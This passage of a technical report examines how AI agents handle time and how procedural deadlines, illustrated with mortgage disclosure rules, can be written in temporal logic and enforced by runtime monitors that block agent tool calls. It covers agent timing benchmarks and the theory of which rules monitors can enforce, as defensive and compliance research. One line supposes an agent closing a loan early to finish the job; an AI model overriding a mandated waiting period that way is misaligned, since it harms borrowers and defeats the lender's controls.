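Larger models have also made mistakes with dates. In *SPAN* (2025), models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet converted dates between calendars with an average accuracy of 34.5 percent, and did worse on future dates. *SOP-Maze* (2025) asked models to work out how long a customer-service agent had left a customer without a reply. The models made significant errors even though every message had a timestamp. Newer models may do better, but an operator can use an ordinary date function for the arithmetic instead. Someone still has to set that function to the right calendar, for example by choosing the correct one of the two definitions of "business day" in the mortgage rules.

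### Remembering to act later

Psychologists use the term "prospective memory" for remembering to do something at a future time or event. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) divides it into forming an intention, retaining it, starting the action and carrying it out. Storing the intention in a file or a long prompt handles retention, but the agent can still fail to start at the right moment.

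*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) took agents through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the agent chose an everyday activity, such as pouring coffee, and decided whether any pending task was due. Some tasks had a set time, such as taking medicine at 21:00, and others depended on an event, such as an appointment slot opening. The agent could see the clock, the email inbox and other sources of information only by querying them.

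The score combines two kinds of error. If TP is the number of tasks the agent did when they were due, FP the number of actions it took when they were not due, and FN the number of due tasks it missed, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

An agent that acts at every opportunity would miss few deadlines but break many waiting periods.

Liu and Gabriel tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, in eight set-ups. The highest score, 65.1 percent, came from a set-up where the agent could switch on periodic reminders to check its sources. Agents with a written to-do list scored 62.8 percent and took fewer wrong actions. Agents with automatic reminders every 30 minutes scored 57.8 percent and took many more wrong actions. Automatic reminders worked better than the other set-ups for tasks whose trigger was hidden somewhere other than the clock, but agents still completed only 15.8 percent of those tasks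 on time.

An agent can hand a task to a scheduler immediately instead of having to remember it. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated smart home. If a user asks for the lights to go off in ten minutes, the agent must convert this into a clock time and register the commands, which the simulator then runs. GPT-5.1, the best of the 18 agents, succeeded on 60 percent of feasible requests with a set time, 72 percent of those tied to the end of an appliance's cycle, and 56 percent of those that required coordinating several appliances.

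Miscalculated times and sequences caused a quarter of GPT-4.1's failures on feasible scheduling requests, while wrong devices or commands caused 40 percent. The simulator confirms that a schedule is registered but does not notify the agent if a command later fails. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to review its own schedules, it corrected at most 18.5 percent of the failures on one type of request and none on another. When the system reported each failure immediately, GPT-4.1 recovered in 55 to 67 percent of cases. A scheduler therefore needs to report what happened at the scheduled time, and something has to restart the agent to deal with failures.

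Newer agents still have this problem. *Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) adapted the same simulator for a benchmark of physical environments. Fifteen of its tasks had timing criteria, such as letting a device run for a set period or cancelling a scheduled action that had become unsafe. Claude Code with Opus 5 met all timing criteria on 10 of the 15 tasks, and Codex with either GPT-6 Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 8. A difference of two tasks is too small to show which system is better.

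The agents in Claude Code and Codex often scheduled the future steps, but a device was in the wrong state at a later checkpoint or the room had not reached its target condition by the deadline. In Hermes, another agent framework, some agents never scheduled the required future steps. In Pi, a fourth framework, failed requests to the model interrupted some runs. Opus 5 did worse on the timing criteria in Hermes and Pi than in Claude Code, so the framework also affects the result. Average scores can hide these failures. Claude Code with Opus 5 scored 93.6 percent on the smart-home tasks overall but missed at least one timing criterion on a third of the timed ones.

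### Predicting and controlling one's own duration

Garikaparthi asked four models to estimate how many seconds they would need for each of 68 short tasks, and then timed them. The median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. Two small open models gave estimates with no significant relation to the actual times. Estimates were off by a factor of 5 to 10 on six longer tasks that required the agent to use tools, such as building a web page or debugging a project. Estimates made after the tasks were no better. GPT-4o estimated that it had spent 30 seconds on tasks that had run for 10 minutes.

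More recent agents make smaller errors. In October 2026, *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three agents on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. It compared each agent's forecast of how long a task would take with the time taken in a separate run that had no time limit. The typical error was a factor of 2.6 for Fable 5.1, 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 3.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most forecasts were too high, so an agent that plans with them will usually, but not always, start early enough.

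In the main experiment, the researchers told the agents to keep working on a task for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent attempted every task with three different periods, the longest typically 16 times the shortest. A run counted as on time if it ended within 5 percent of the requested period.

| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Typical deviation | Increase in runtime when asked for 16 times longer |
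|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86× | 1.9× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77× | 5.0× |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18× | 12.1× |

All three agents could check the time, so access to a clock does not explain the differences. The framework does not explain most of them either, since a clear gap remained when the researchers ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, whatever the instruction. When asked to take 75 seconds on one hard question, it reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, began counting from there, and answered after 15 minutes.

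Agents that finished on time did not always work for the whole period. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs whose transcripts the researchers could classify, the agent explicitly slept after it appeared to have finished. Sleeping is the right behavior for a waiting period, but it requires the session to stay open throughout. The longest requested duration was 60 hours, less than three full days, and only four tasks had requested durations of more than 8.3 hours.

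A clock helps much more with measuring time that has already passed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the agents how long their finished runs on 23 tasks had taken. The answers were almost exact when the agents had a tool that reported the elapsed time. Agents without the tool still did well if they could see timestamps and other clues in the transcript. When the researchers removed those clues, Sol's typical error grew from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, and the other two agents' errors reached a factor of about 2.6.

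### The three-day mortgage wait

In the earlier example, the borrower acknowledges the Closing Disclosure on a Monday and the loan may close on Thursday. A clock tool helps with this wait only in part:

| Ability | Effect of a clock tool | What the three-day wait also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a clock | Repairs it, if the agent calls the tool and uses the answer | A timestamp on the borrower's acknowledgement |
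| Computing a date | Supplies today's date but not the closing date | A date function that skips Sundays and federal holidays |
| Remembering to act later | None while the agent is not running | A timer outside the model that starts the agent on Thursday |
| Predicting one's own duration | Measures past work but does not forecast new work | Very little, since the work takes far less time than the wait |

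If the clock is trustworthy, the software can add the date to every message so that the agent doesn't have to check the time. It can also calculate the earliest closing date and give the agent that date instead of the rule. The agent then only has to compare two dates, although it may still decide to close early to finish the job.

The timer must also respond to changes. If a corrected disclosure restarts the waiting period on Wednesday, something has to cancel the closing scheduled for Thursday, and a clock tool cannot do that.

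Predicting how long a task will take matters more for the Loan Estimate deadline, because an agent that starts preparing the estimate on the last afternoon may not finish that day.

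## How is a procedural rule written so that a program can check it?

The sentence "no closing before disclosure" is enough for a clerk to work with, but a program also needs instructions on which entries in the trace count as a closing or a disclosure, whether both must concern the same loan, and what to conclude about a loan that never closes. Somebody has to settle these points to write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens before, after, always or eventually.

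### Formulas and traces

A formula is built from propositions, which are true or false at each position in the trace. In ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues' program for checking traces, a proposition may be that the agent called a certain tool, that an argument or a result matches a pattern, or that the number of calls so far is below a limit. Each of the agent's actions has one position, and ContrAgent adds the tool's result to that position when it arrives, so the "next" position holds the agent's next action, not the tool's reply.

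Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines propositions using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if ... then" (→) and operators about time. It originally described traces that never end. An agent's session ends, so LTLf, a version for finite traces, suits it better. The table applies eight operators, four about the future and four about the past, to one trace of four events. Each row shows the events at which its example is true.

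| Operator | Example | 1: apply | 2: estimate | 3: disclose | 4: close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next (X) | `next disclose` | no | yes | no | no |
| Eventually (F) | `eventually disclose` | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Always (G) | `always ¬disclose` | no | no | no | yes |
| Until (U) | `¬close until disclose` | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Previously (Y) | `previously disclose` | no | no | no | yes |
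| Once (O) | `once disclose` | no | no | yes | yes |
| Historically (H) | `historically ¬close` | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Since (S) | `¬close since disclose` | no | no | yes | no |

All of these operators except "next" and "previously" include the current event. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first event, so a rule that must hold throughout a session usually begins with "always".

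A rule that uses "next" must also cover the last event of a trace, which has nothing after it. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026) define two kinds of "next" in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*. The ordinary kind is false at the last event, and the weak kind is true there. Suppose an agent must send a confirmation immediately after each refund. If the session ends right after a refund, the agent has broken the rule under the ordinary "next" but not under the weak one.

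"Until" also has a weak and a strong form. The formula `¬close until disclose` looks like a translation of "no closing before disclosure", but it also requires a disclosure to happen at some point. If the borrower withdraws before any disclosure, the loan never closes and the lender has done nothing wrong, yet the formula is false. Weak until drops the extra requirement:

`¬close weak-until disclose` = `(¬close until disclose) ∨ always ¬close`

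The same rule with a past-time operator is `always (close → once disclose)`. Either version accepts a single event that is both a disclosure and a closing. If the tools allow such an event, the rule needs `previously once disclose`, which covers only earlier positions.

### From a formula to an automaton

Software can turn any LTLf formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that changes state as it reads each event. For "no closing before disclosure" with weak until, three states are enough:

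| Current state | After a disclosure | After a closing | After any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Disclosed | Broken | Waiting |
| Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

The automaton starts in Waiting. If the agent takes an application, closes the loan and then sends the disclosure, the states after each step are Waiting, Broken and Broken. The monitor has to store only the current state, so each check takes the same time however long the trace is.

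A monitor usually has to judge a trace before it is complete. Winkler and colleagues use four verdicts, which depend on two questions:

| Verdict | Does the trace so far satisfy the rule? | Could later events change that? |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently satisfied | Yes | No |
| Currently satisfied | Yes | Yes |
| Currently violated | No | Yes |
| Permanently violated | No | No |

Software can assign one of these verdicts to each state of the automaton in advance, based on which states can still be reached from it. A trace that ends in Waiting satisfies the rule, but a closing could still lead to Broken, so the verdict is "currently satisfied". Disclosed is permanently satisfied, and Broken is permanently violated. With strong until, the verdict in Waiting would be "currently violated", because the disclosure is still missing.

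The rule `always (apply → eventually estimate)` never gets a permanent verdict during a session. An application makes it currently violated, and an estimate makes it currently satisfied until the next application. When the session ends, the current verdict becomes final, and ContrAgent counts an application that still has no estimate as a failure. Before then, ContrAgent refuses a call only if it would cause a permanent violation. If it also refused calls that cause a current violation, it would block every action that creates a new obligation.

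Joining many rules into one formula can make the automaton extremely large. Progression avoids building the automaton by having the monitor rewrite the formula after each event into whatever remains to be checked. For example, the rule `¬close weak-until disclose` stays the same after an application, becomes "true" after a disclosure, and becomes "false" after a closing.

In Winkler and colleagues' tests on formulas without arithmetic, progression handled 18 percent more benchmark cases than automata, which timed out on large formulas. Running both methods in parallel handled about 30 percent more. Where both methods finished, automata were about twice as fast. ContrAgent also uses progression, with a separate formula for each rule. It does not check after every event whether the remaining formula can still be satisfied, so it may detect a permanent violation later than necessary.

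Rules that compare numbers across events are harder to check. Winkler and colleagues give the example of a value that must keep rising and must equal 2 at some point. If the value goes from 0 to 3, no later event can satisfy the rule. An automaton that treats each comparison as a separate yes-or-no proposition still returns "currently violated", because it doesn't represent how the comparisons are related. No algorithm can find the right verdict for every formula of this kind. ContrAgent avoids the problem by keeping counts and totals outside the logic and comparing them with fixed limits at each event.

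### Adding time limits and variables

LTL can express the order of events but not the time between them. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time bounds called metric windows. For example, `eventually(≤3d) estimate` means that an estimate follows within three days. The bounds are fixed numbers in the formula, and the monitor checks them against the timestamps in the trace.

A lender also has many loans open at once. If the rule used a plain proposition `disclose`, a disclosure on one loan would permit the lender to close another. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) therefore adds variables, so that `disclose(l)` refers to a particular loan l. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) uses such variables in rules for a simulated medical-evacuation agent, so that permission to share one casualty's record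 with one partner does not allow the agent to share another casualty's record.

The formulas below express four of the mortgage rules, using calendar days instead of business days for now. Each formula applies to every loan l at every point in the trace, and `fee` excludes the permitted charge for a credit report.

- No fee before the borrower has the Loan Estimate and intends to proceed: `fee(l) → once (intent(l) ∧ once estimate_received(l))`
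- Seven-day wait: `close(l) → once(≥7d) estimate_sent(l)`
- No revised estimate after the Closing Disclosure: `revised_estimate(l) → ¬once disclosure_sent(l)`
- Three-day deadline: `apply(l) → eventually(≤3d) (estimate_sent(l) ∨ withdrawn(l) ∨ declined(l))`

The formulas for the fee, the seven-day wait and the revised estimate refer only to past events, so the trace already contains everything needed to evaluate them when the agent proposes a call. Kekatos and colleagues wrote all their temporal rules this way, so later events never change a verdict. This also means their framework cannot express an open-ended requirement such as "the casualty must reach a surgical facility".

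The deadline looks forward, but a missed deadline can also be written as a condition on the past:

`¬(estimate_sent(l) ∨ withdrawn(l) ∨ declined(l)) since(>3d) apply(l)`

This formula is true if an application arrived more than three days ago and nothing has settled it since. A monitor that evaluates formulas only when a new entry arrives won't detect the missed deadline until the next entry. The surrounding software can prevent this delay by adding clock entries to the trace at regular intervals.

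Researchers have only recently worked out which timed formulas a monitor can decide. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two requirements for a system that never stops. If every request must eventually lead to a grant, a monitor can never reach a final verdict, because a missing grant may still come and a new request may still go unanswered. If the grant must come within 5 time units, the monitor can report a violation as soon as 5 units pass without one.

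Their general result for MTL makes this easy to check from the formula itself. A monitor can detect every violation if each "until" without a time limit stands under an odd number of negations, and every case of satisfaction if each stands under an even number. "Eventually" is a special case of "until", and `always p` is short for `¬eventually ¬p`. The deadline rule therefore has one "until" without a time limit, which comes from "always" and stands under one negation, so a monitor can detect every violation. Without the three-day limit, the inner "eventually" would count too. It stands under two negations, so the formula would meet neither condition.

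### A waiting period that restarts

The obvious formula for the three-day wait after the borrower receives the Closing Disclosure copies the one for the seven-day wait:

**Version 1:** `close(l) → once(≥3d) disclosed(l)`

Suppose the borrower receives the disclosure on June 1. On June 8 the lender adds a prepayment penalty and the borrower receives a corrected disclosure. The agent proposes to close on June 9. Version 1 allows this because the June 1 disclosure is more than three days old, even though the borrower would have only one day to consider the new terms.

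The formula has to require that a disclosure occurred and that none occurred in the past three days:

**Version 2:** `close(l) → once disclosed(l) ∧ ¬once(<3d) disclosed(l)`

Both halves are necessary because a loan with no disclosure would satisfy the second. The window is "less than three days" so that the loan can close exactly three days after receipt.

Version 2 corrects the general error, but it still doesn't match the mortgage rule. Only three kinds of change restart the wait, so a corrected spelling mistake should not delay the closing. Version 2 also allows a closing when the lender has added a penalty but has not sent a corrected disclosure, because the borrower has received nothing in the past three days. Let `restart(l)` be the receipt of the first disclosure or of a correction for one of the three changes, and let `changed(l)` be such a change to the loan:

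**Version 3:** `close(l) → (¬changed(l) since restart(l)) ∧ ¬once(<3d) restart(l)`

The table shows how the versions treat a closing proposed on June 9, after a first disclosure on June 1.

| Event on June 8 | Correct decision | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender adds penalty; borrower receives correction | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Borrower receives corrected spelling | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Allow |
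| Lender adds penalty; borrower receives nothing | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Refuse |

A test using only ordinary loans, with one disclosure and no changes, would not distinguish the versions. Anyone writing such a rule should test it on traces where the earlier event happens twice, or should have happened again but did not.

### Timestamps and missing windows

A single tool call can make several facts true at once. For example, it may move a record to a new location and open a channel to another organisation. Kekatos and colleagues point out that these facts must share one timestamp. If the software passes them to the monitor as successive steps, the apparent time between other events grows with the number of facts, and the windows become inaccurate without any error message. A rule that looks for two facts at the same position would also fail to match.

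In the same study, Kekatos and colleagues showed what a monitor misses without windows by checking 18 traces (32 time points in total) from their medical-evacuation simulation with two existing programs. MonPoly supports MFOTL, including its windows. DejaVu supports variables and past-time operators, but its basic version has no windows, so the researchers removed the time limits from the rules they gave it.

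MonPoly and the researchers' own monitor found violations at the same six time points. DejaVu found five of them. It missed an aircraft that had all its clearances but took off more than an hour after the report of an urgent casualty, because without the one-hour window, the rule required only that a report existed. The researchers did not test DejaVu's extension for timed rules, so the miss reflects the missing window rather than the quality of the program. They also designed the violations themselves, so one in six is not an estimate of how often windows matter in practice.

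### What a fixed window cannot express

A wait of three business days can't be written as a fixed number of calendar days, because Sundays and holidays can lengthen it. If a borrower received the Closing Disclosure on Monday, June 1, 2026, the loan could close on Thursday, three days later. If the borrower received it on Thursday, July 2, the loan could not close until Tuesday, July 7, five days later, because a holiday and a Sunday fell within the wait.

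The solution is to compute the date outside the logic and record it as data. When the borrower receives the disclosure, a date function works out the earliest closing date e, and the software adds `restart(l, e)` to the trace. The monitor then finds the latest such entry and compares its date with today's:

`close(l, today) → there is an e with ((¬restart(l, any date)) since restart(l, e)) ∧ e ≤ today`

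This replaces the three-day window in Version 3 but keeps the condition about unreported changes. Computing the date at the start is also consistent with the CFPB's Juneteenth guidance, which uses the calendar in force when the period begins.

The monitor must be able to compare dates. According to Kekatos and colleagues, programs like DejaVu can test only whether two values are equal, not which is larger. With such a program, other software would have to compare the dates and record the result as a fact. The ban on issuing a revised Loan Estimate on the same day as the Closing Disclosure also depends on calendar dates. A revised estimate issued at 9 a.m. and a disclosure issued at noon that day would satisfy the formula above but violate the regulation.

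Some time limits depend on the individual case. In *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026), an emergency vehicle requests a green light from a roadside computer. The computer's time to decide is the vehicle's distance divided by its speed, so it has 20 seconds if the vehicle is 300 metres away and travelling at 15 metres per second. The decision also relies on periodic evidence that nobody has tampered with the computer, and this evidence must not be too old.

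Nikou and colleagues calculate two separate margins. With D for the time available and F for the greatest acceptable age of the evidence, these are:

- Response margin = D − (time of decision − time of request)
- Freshness margin = F − (time of decision − time of evidence)

Both must be at least zero. A system that reports only "refused" doesn't show whether the evidence was too old or the decision too late. Even with a separate label for each failure, badly chosen limits can keep one label from ever being used. If the evidence predates the request and F, the maximum age of the evidence, is no longer than D, the time allowed between request and decision, then every late decision also rests on evidence that is too old. Because the system checks the evidence first, it never reports a decision as late. The same could happen to an agent that needs a recent approval and must also answer by a deadline.

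MFOTL is also limited in handling chains of unknown length. Kekatos and colleagues sketch a proof that no single formula, applied to networks of every size, can express that a record cannot reach a forbidden place through any series of open channels. For a small network with a known maximum size, a rule could list every possible path. Otherwise, a separate program has to search the network.

### From policy text to formulas

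Compliance staff write rules in ordinary language, and language models can draft the formulas from their documents. Amazon offers software that does this for Dogwood, its open-source language for rules about agents' tool calls. The software splits a document into single rules, sets aside those that Dogwood cannot express, and has a model translate the rest. A compiler then checks that each formula is well formed and refers to existing tools and fields, and returns any errors to the model. The compiler cannot check whether a formula has the intended meaning, so Amazon tells customers to compare each one with the original sentence.

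Often the sentence itself is incomplete. Amazon advises authors to specify these details:

- whether "after a transfer" means an attempted transfer or a successful one
- how long ago "recently" is, and whether the period slides with the clock or resets at a calendar boundary
- whether "three transfers per hour" applies to each caller or to each account
- whether the limit is "more than three" or "at least three"

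"Wait three days after the disclosure" has similar gaps, since the three days could start when the lender sends the document or when the borrower receives it. As *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes, an ambiguous sentence may not have a single correct formula. Better translation cannot resolve the ambiguity, so somebody with authority over the rule has to choose which meaning applies.

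#### How accurate the drafts are

*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models translate English into LTL. The test used 1,475 LTL formulas that a program generated at random, each with four English descriptions. A translation counted as correct if it was logically equivalent to the original formula, even when it looked different.

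| Model | Without examples in the prompt | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| Mistral Medium | 51.3% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5% | 46.7% |

Accuracy fell as the formulas became larger, had more nested time operators or required larger automata. The length of the English sentence had little effect once these factors were taken into account. Random formulas are probably more complicated than most office procedures, so models may do better on a simple waiting period, and newer models may do better too.

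However, the propositions in this test were placeholders. When Bayat and colleagues replaced them with instructions for a robot moving between coloured regions, Claude Opus 4.7 translated only 48.4 percent correctly. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) had already criticised earlier benchmarks, on which systems achieved near-perfect scores, for not testing whether propositions matched the right things in a new environment. ContrAgent does this matching in a separate step. A model first writes a formula with placeholders, and ordinary code then connects these to a fixed list of tests on tool calls.

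How well models translate a rule also depends on the kind of rule. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), models did well on rules that clearly stated a condition and the required response. But on one requirement they consistently misused "if ... then" and produced a formula that contradicted the text. Such an error could turn "close only after disclosure" into "after disclosure, close". The models also did poorly on rules about particular roles, and the study recommends that people check these formulas.

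Small models need more help. *LTLGuard* (2026) tested four open models with at most 14 billion parameters. The largest gains in correct meaning tended to come from restricting the output to valid formulas while also adding relevant examples to the prompt.

In the studies that Dantas and colleagues surveyed, leading models wrote well-formed LTL more than 90 percent of the time, but the formulas often had the wrong meaning. This is dangerous because a monitor with a wrong formula can report no violations when the agent has broken the rule.

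#### Finding errors in a draft

A solver is a program that searches for a way to make a formula true. It can find some errors in a formula without any information about the intended meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) uses a solver to reject formulas that no trace can satisfy and formulas that every trace satisfies, since neither can be a useful rule. The solver can also compare two drafts by looking for a trace that satisfies one but not the other, which gives a reviewer a concrete case to accept or reject.

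Back-translation turns the formula back into English so that a person can compare it with the original rule. Bayat and colleagues do this with fixed templates, such as "always ... holds", and ask the user to confirm the result. ContrAgent's formulas are also translated back into ordinary language for human review. Fixed templates produce stilted sentences, but a language model doing the translation might hide a mistake that the reviewer needs to see.

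*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a way to automate more of the comparison. A model translates a rule into logic, the logic back into English, and that English into logic again. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they are not, a model identifies the step that went wrong and repairs it, with up to three attempts.

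The test covered 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. It used first-order logic without time operators, so the results are only indirect evidence about temporal rules. The table shows how often the two formulas agreed.

| Rules | Translation and repair | Diagnosis | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% |
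| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.3% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.1% | 94.7% |

The two formulas can agree and both be wrong. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version will lack it too, and the second formula will match the first. A separate language model compared the English versions with the original rules. Across all the repair methods tested, it found a changed meaning in about 16 percent of the rules whose formulas agreed and 29 percent of those whose formulas did not. That model also makes mistakes, but given these figures, a person should probably still read the rules that pass.

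#### Rules that resist translation

Every repair method failed on 26 of the Texas rules. Amrollahi and colleagues found four recurring causes: exceptions, nested combinations of "and" and "or", numerical limits that depend on another value, and concepts missing from the vocabulary supplied to the model. They also translated each rule separately, which works poorly for laws with many cross-references.

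The mortgage rules have several of these features. The emergency waiver is an exception, the restart of the three-day wait depends on a list of alternatives, and the definition of "business day" is in another section of the regulation. A model given only the sentence about the waiting period lacks the definition it needs to count the days correctly.

Other rules cannot be written in the chosen language. Amazon's software sets aside a ban on wire transfers at weekends and on bank holidays, because Dogwood has no holiday calendar and no function for the day of the week. It also sets aside an instruction to redact social security numbers, which requires an action rather than a decision to allow or refuse one. A duty to act in the customer's best interest contains no condition a program could test. Setting such rules aside is safer than producing a formula that looks valid but enforces a different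 rule.

#### Conflicts between rules

Rules that are correct individually may be impossible to follow together. In ContrAgent, each rule has an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee about the agent's behavior. A solver checks whether any trace can satisfy all the assumptions and guarantees at once. If none can, it looks for the smallest sets of rules that clash. It ignores sets whose assumptions cannot all be true together, since those rules never all apply at the same time. The solver also receives basic facts about numbers, for example that a count of at most 5 cannot be more than 7.

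This test can miss a conflict that arises only in certain circumstances. For example, one rule requires sending a revised Loan Estimate once the interest rate is fixed, and another bans sending one after the Closing Disclosure. A loan whose rate is fixed early satisfies both rules, so the solver finds a valid trace and reports no conflict. It would find the conflict if the author added the assumption that the borrower fixes the rate after the Closing Disclosure. Authors can test for such problems by combining each event that triggers a duty with each event that triggers a ban, and asking the solver whether the agent can still comply.

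## Which timing rules can be enforced by blocking actions?

A monitor with a correct formula can recognise a broken rule, but a lender wants to prevent the breach. The usual tool is a blocking monitor, which can refuse a proposed tool call before it runs but cannot make calls itself. It can enforce the ordering rules and waiting periods in the mortgage example. A short proof shows that it cannot enforce the deadlines.

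### What a monitor can refuse

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a running program, called the target. The monitor sees each step just before the target takes it, and stops the target if the step would break the rule. Firewalls and the file access controls in operating systems work this way. Xiao and colleagues apply the model to agents, but their monitor refuses a single call and lets the agent continue. According to Schneider, a monitor that can choose between stopping the target and notifying it can enforce the same rules as one that can only stop it.

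The monitor has no information about what the target will do next or might have done instead. This limits the rules it can enforce in three ways:

- The rule must judge each run by itself. A ban on leaking a secret through a program's output does not qualify, because showing that the output depends on the secret requires comparing several possible runs.
- The monitor cannot count on a later step to repair a breach. The target might stop before the repair, so the monitor has to refuse any step that leaves the trace in violation.
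- The monitor must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties. Every violation of a safety property occurs within a finite part of the trace, and nothing that happens later can repair it. For example, "No closing before disclosure" is a safety property because a disclosure on Friday does not undo a closing on Thursday. "Every application eventually gets an estimate" is not a safety property, because as long as the trace is unfinished, the estimate could still come.

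Schneider proved that a monitor that works by stopping its target can enforce only safety properties, but it cannot enforce all of them. His counterexample is a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. This rule is a safety property because a breach cannot be undone once the limit has passed. The monitor cannot enforce it, however, because time keeps passing after the target is stopped.

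The monitor can enforce a deadline counted in the target's own steps by halting the target before it takes one step too many. For an agent, this makes "answer the customer within ten tool calls" enforceable in Schneider's sense, but not "answer within ten minutes". Enforcing the ten-call rule still does not guarantee an answer, because an agent halted after ten calls has kept the rule even if it never answered the customer.

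### Events a monitor can only observe

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) builds this exception into the theory. It divides events into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and only observable ones, which it can't. Clock ticks are only observable. In the mortgage example, the arrival of an application and the borrower's acknowledgement of a document are also only observable. The closing is controllable if it can happen only through a tool call that the monitor checks.

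A rule can be enforceable in one system but not in another. Suppose that after a failure, a program must undo all its earlier steps before it continues, and a second failure before it finishes undoing them breaks the rule. A monitor can enforce this rule only if it can prevent failures.

Basin and colleagues call a rule enforceable if some program meets four conditions:

- Whenever an event is about to extend a trace that the program has accepted so far, the program reaches a decision in finite time.
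- The program accepts every event that it can only observe, as long as the trace before it was acceptable.
- The traces that the program lets through are exactly the ones that comply with the rule.
- The program accepts the empty trace, so the system complies when it starts.

The third condition requires the monitor to be sound, meaning that it lets no violation through, and transparent, meaning that it never interferes with a trace that complies. Without the transparency requirement, a monitor could enforce every ordering rule and waiting period by refusing all calls.

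Basin and colleagues use this definition to show that a rule is enforceable exactly when it meets three conditions. First, it must be a stricter kind of safety property, in which every violation contains a finite stretch that nothing later can repair and that ends in an event the monitor can prevent. Second, a program must be able to decide whether a finite trace could still be part of a compliant run. Third, the empty trace must comply.

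### Two rules, tick by tick

Basin and colleagues apply the definition to a waiting period and a deadline of the same length:

- Waiting period: after a failure, no login for at least 3 time units.
- Deadline: after a request, a delivery within 3 time units.

The clock sends the monitor one tick per time unit. A failure can happen just before a tick, so it takes four ticks to guarantee that three full units have passed. A login is therefore too early if three or fewer ticks separate it from the failure, and a delivery is late once four ticks have followed the request.

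| Ticks so far | After a failure, the agent proposes a login | After a request, there is still no delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monitor refuses | Rule intact |
| 1 | Monitor refuses | Rule intact |
| 2 | Monitor refuses | Rule intact |
| 3 | Monitor refuses | Rule intact, since a delivery could still come |
| 4 | Monitor allows | Rule broken by the tick itself |

To enforce the waiting period, the monitor counts ticks after a failure and blocks logins until the fourth tick. It must observe the failure and the ticks, but it only needs to block logins.

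For the deadline, no monitor can work. Suppose that one did:

1. A request followed by three ticks complies with the rule, because a delivery may still come. By transparency, the monitor must accept this trace.
2. The next event may be a fourth tick. The monitor can only observe ticks, so it must accept this one too.
3. The trace now contains a request and four ticks without a delivery, which breaks the rule. The monitor has accepted a violation, so it is not sound.

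Both rules are safety properties, since nothing that happens later can repair an early login or a late delivery. A login completes the violation of the first rule, while a clock tick completes the violation of the deadline. A monitor can detect every violation of either rule, but it detects a missed deadline only when it is too late to prevent it.

A program can run this test before anyone deploys a rule. If the rule is a safety property written as a deterministic finite automaton, the program looks for a state from which an observable event leads to a violation. The delivery rule is in such a state after three ticks. The program can also test formulas in metric temporal logic, though the memory it needs can grow exponentially with the formula's size. Basin and colleagues' results cover a fixed, finite set of propositions, so they do not extend directly to formulas with variables for loans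 or customers.

### Which mortgage rules pass the test

The mortgage rules below are all safety properties, so we can classify each one by asking which event completes a violation and whether the monitor can block that event. In the table, we assume that the agent can charge fees, send documents and close loans only through calls that the monitor checks.

| Rule | Event that completes a violation | Can a monitor block it? |
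|---|---|---|
| No fee before the borrower has the Loan Estimate and intends to proceed | The agent charges the fee | Yes |
| Seven-business-day wait after the Loan Estimate goes out | The loan closes | Yes |
| Three-business-day wait after the borrower receives the Closing Disclosure, including restarts | The loan closes | Yes |
| Other corrections must reach the borrower by closing | The loan closes | Yes |
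| No revised Loan Estimate on or after the day of the Closing Disclosure | The agent sends whichever document comes second | Yes |
| Loan Estimate within three business days of the application | The third business day ends | No |
| Revised Loan Estimate within three business days of fixing the interest rate | The third business day ends | No |

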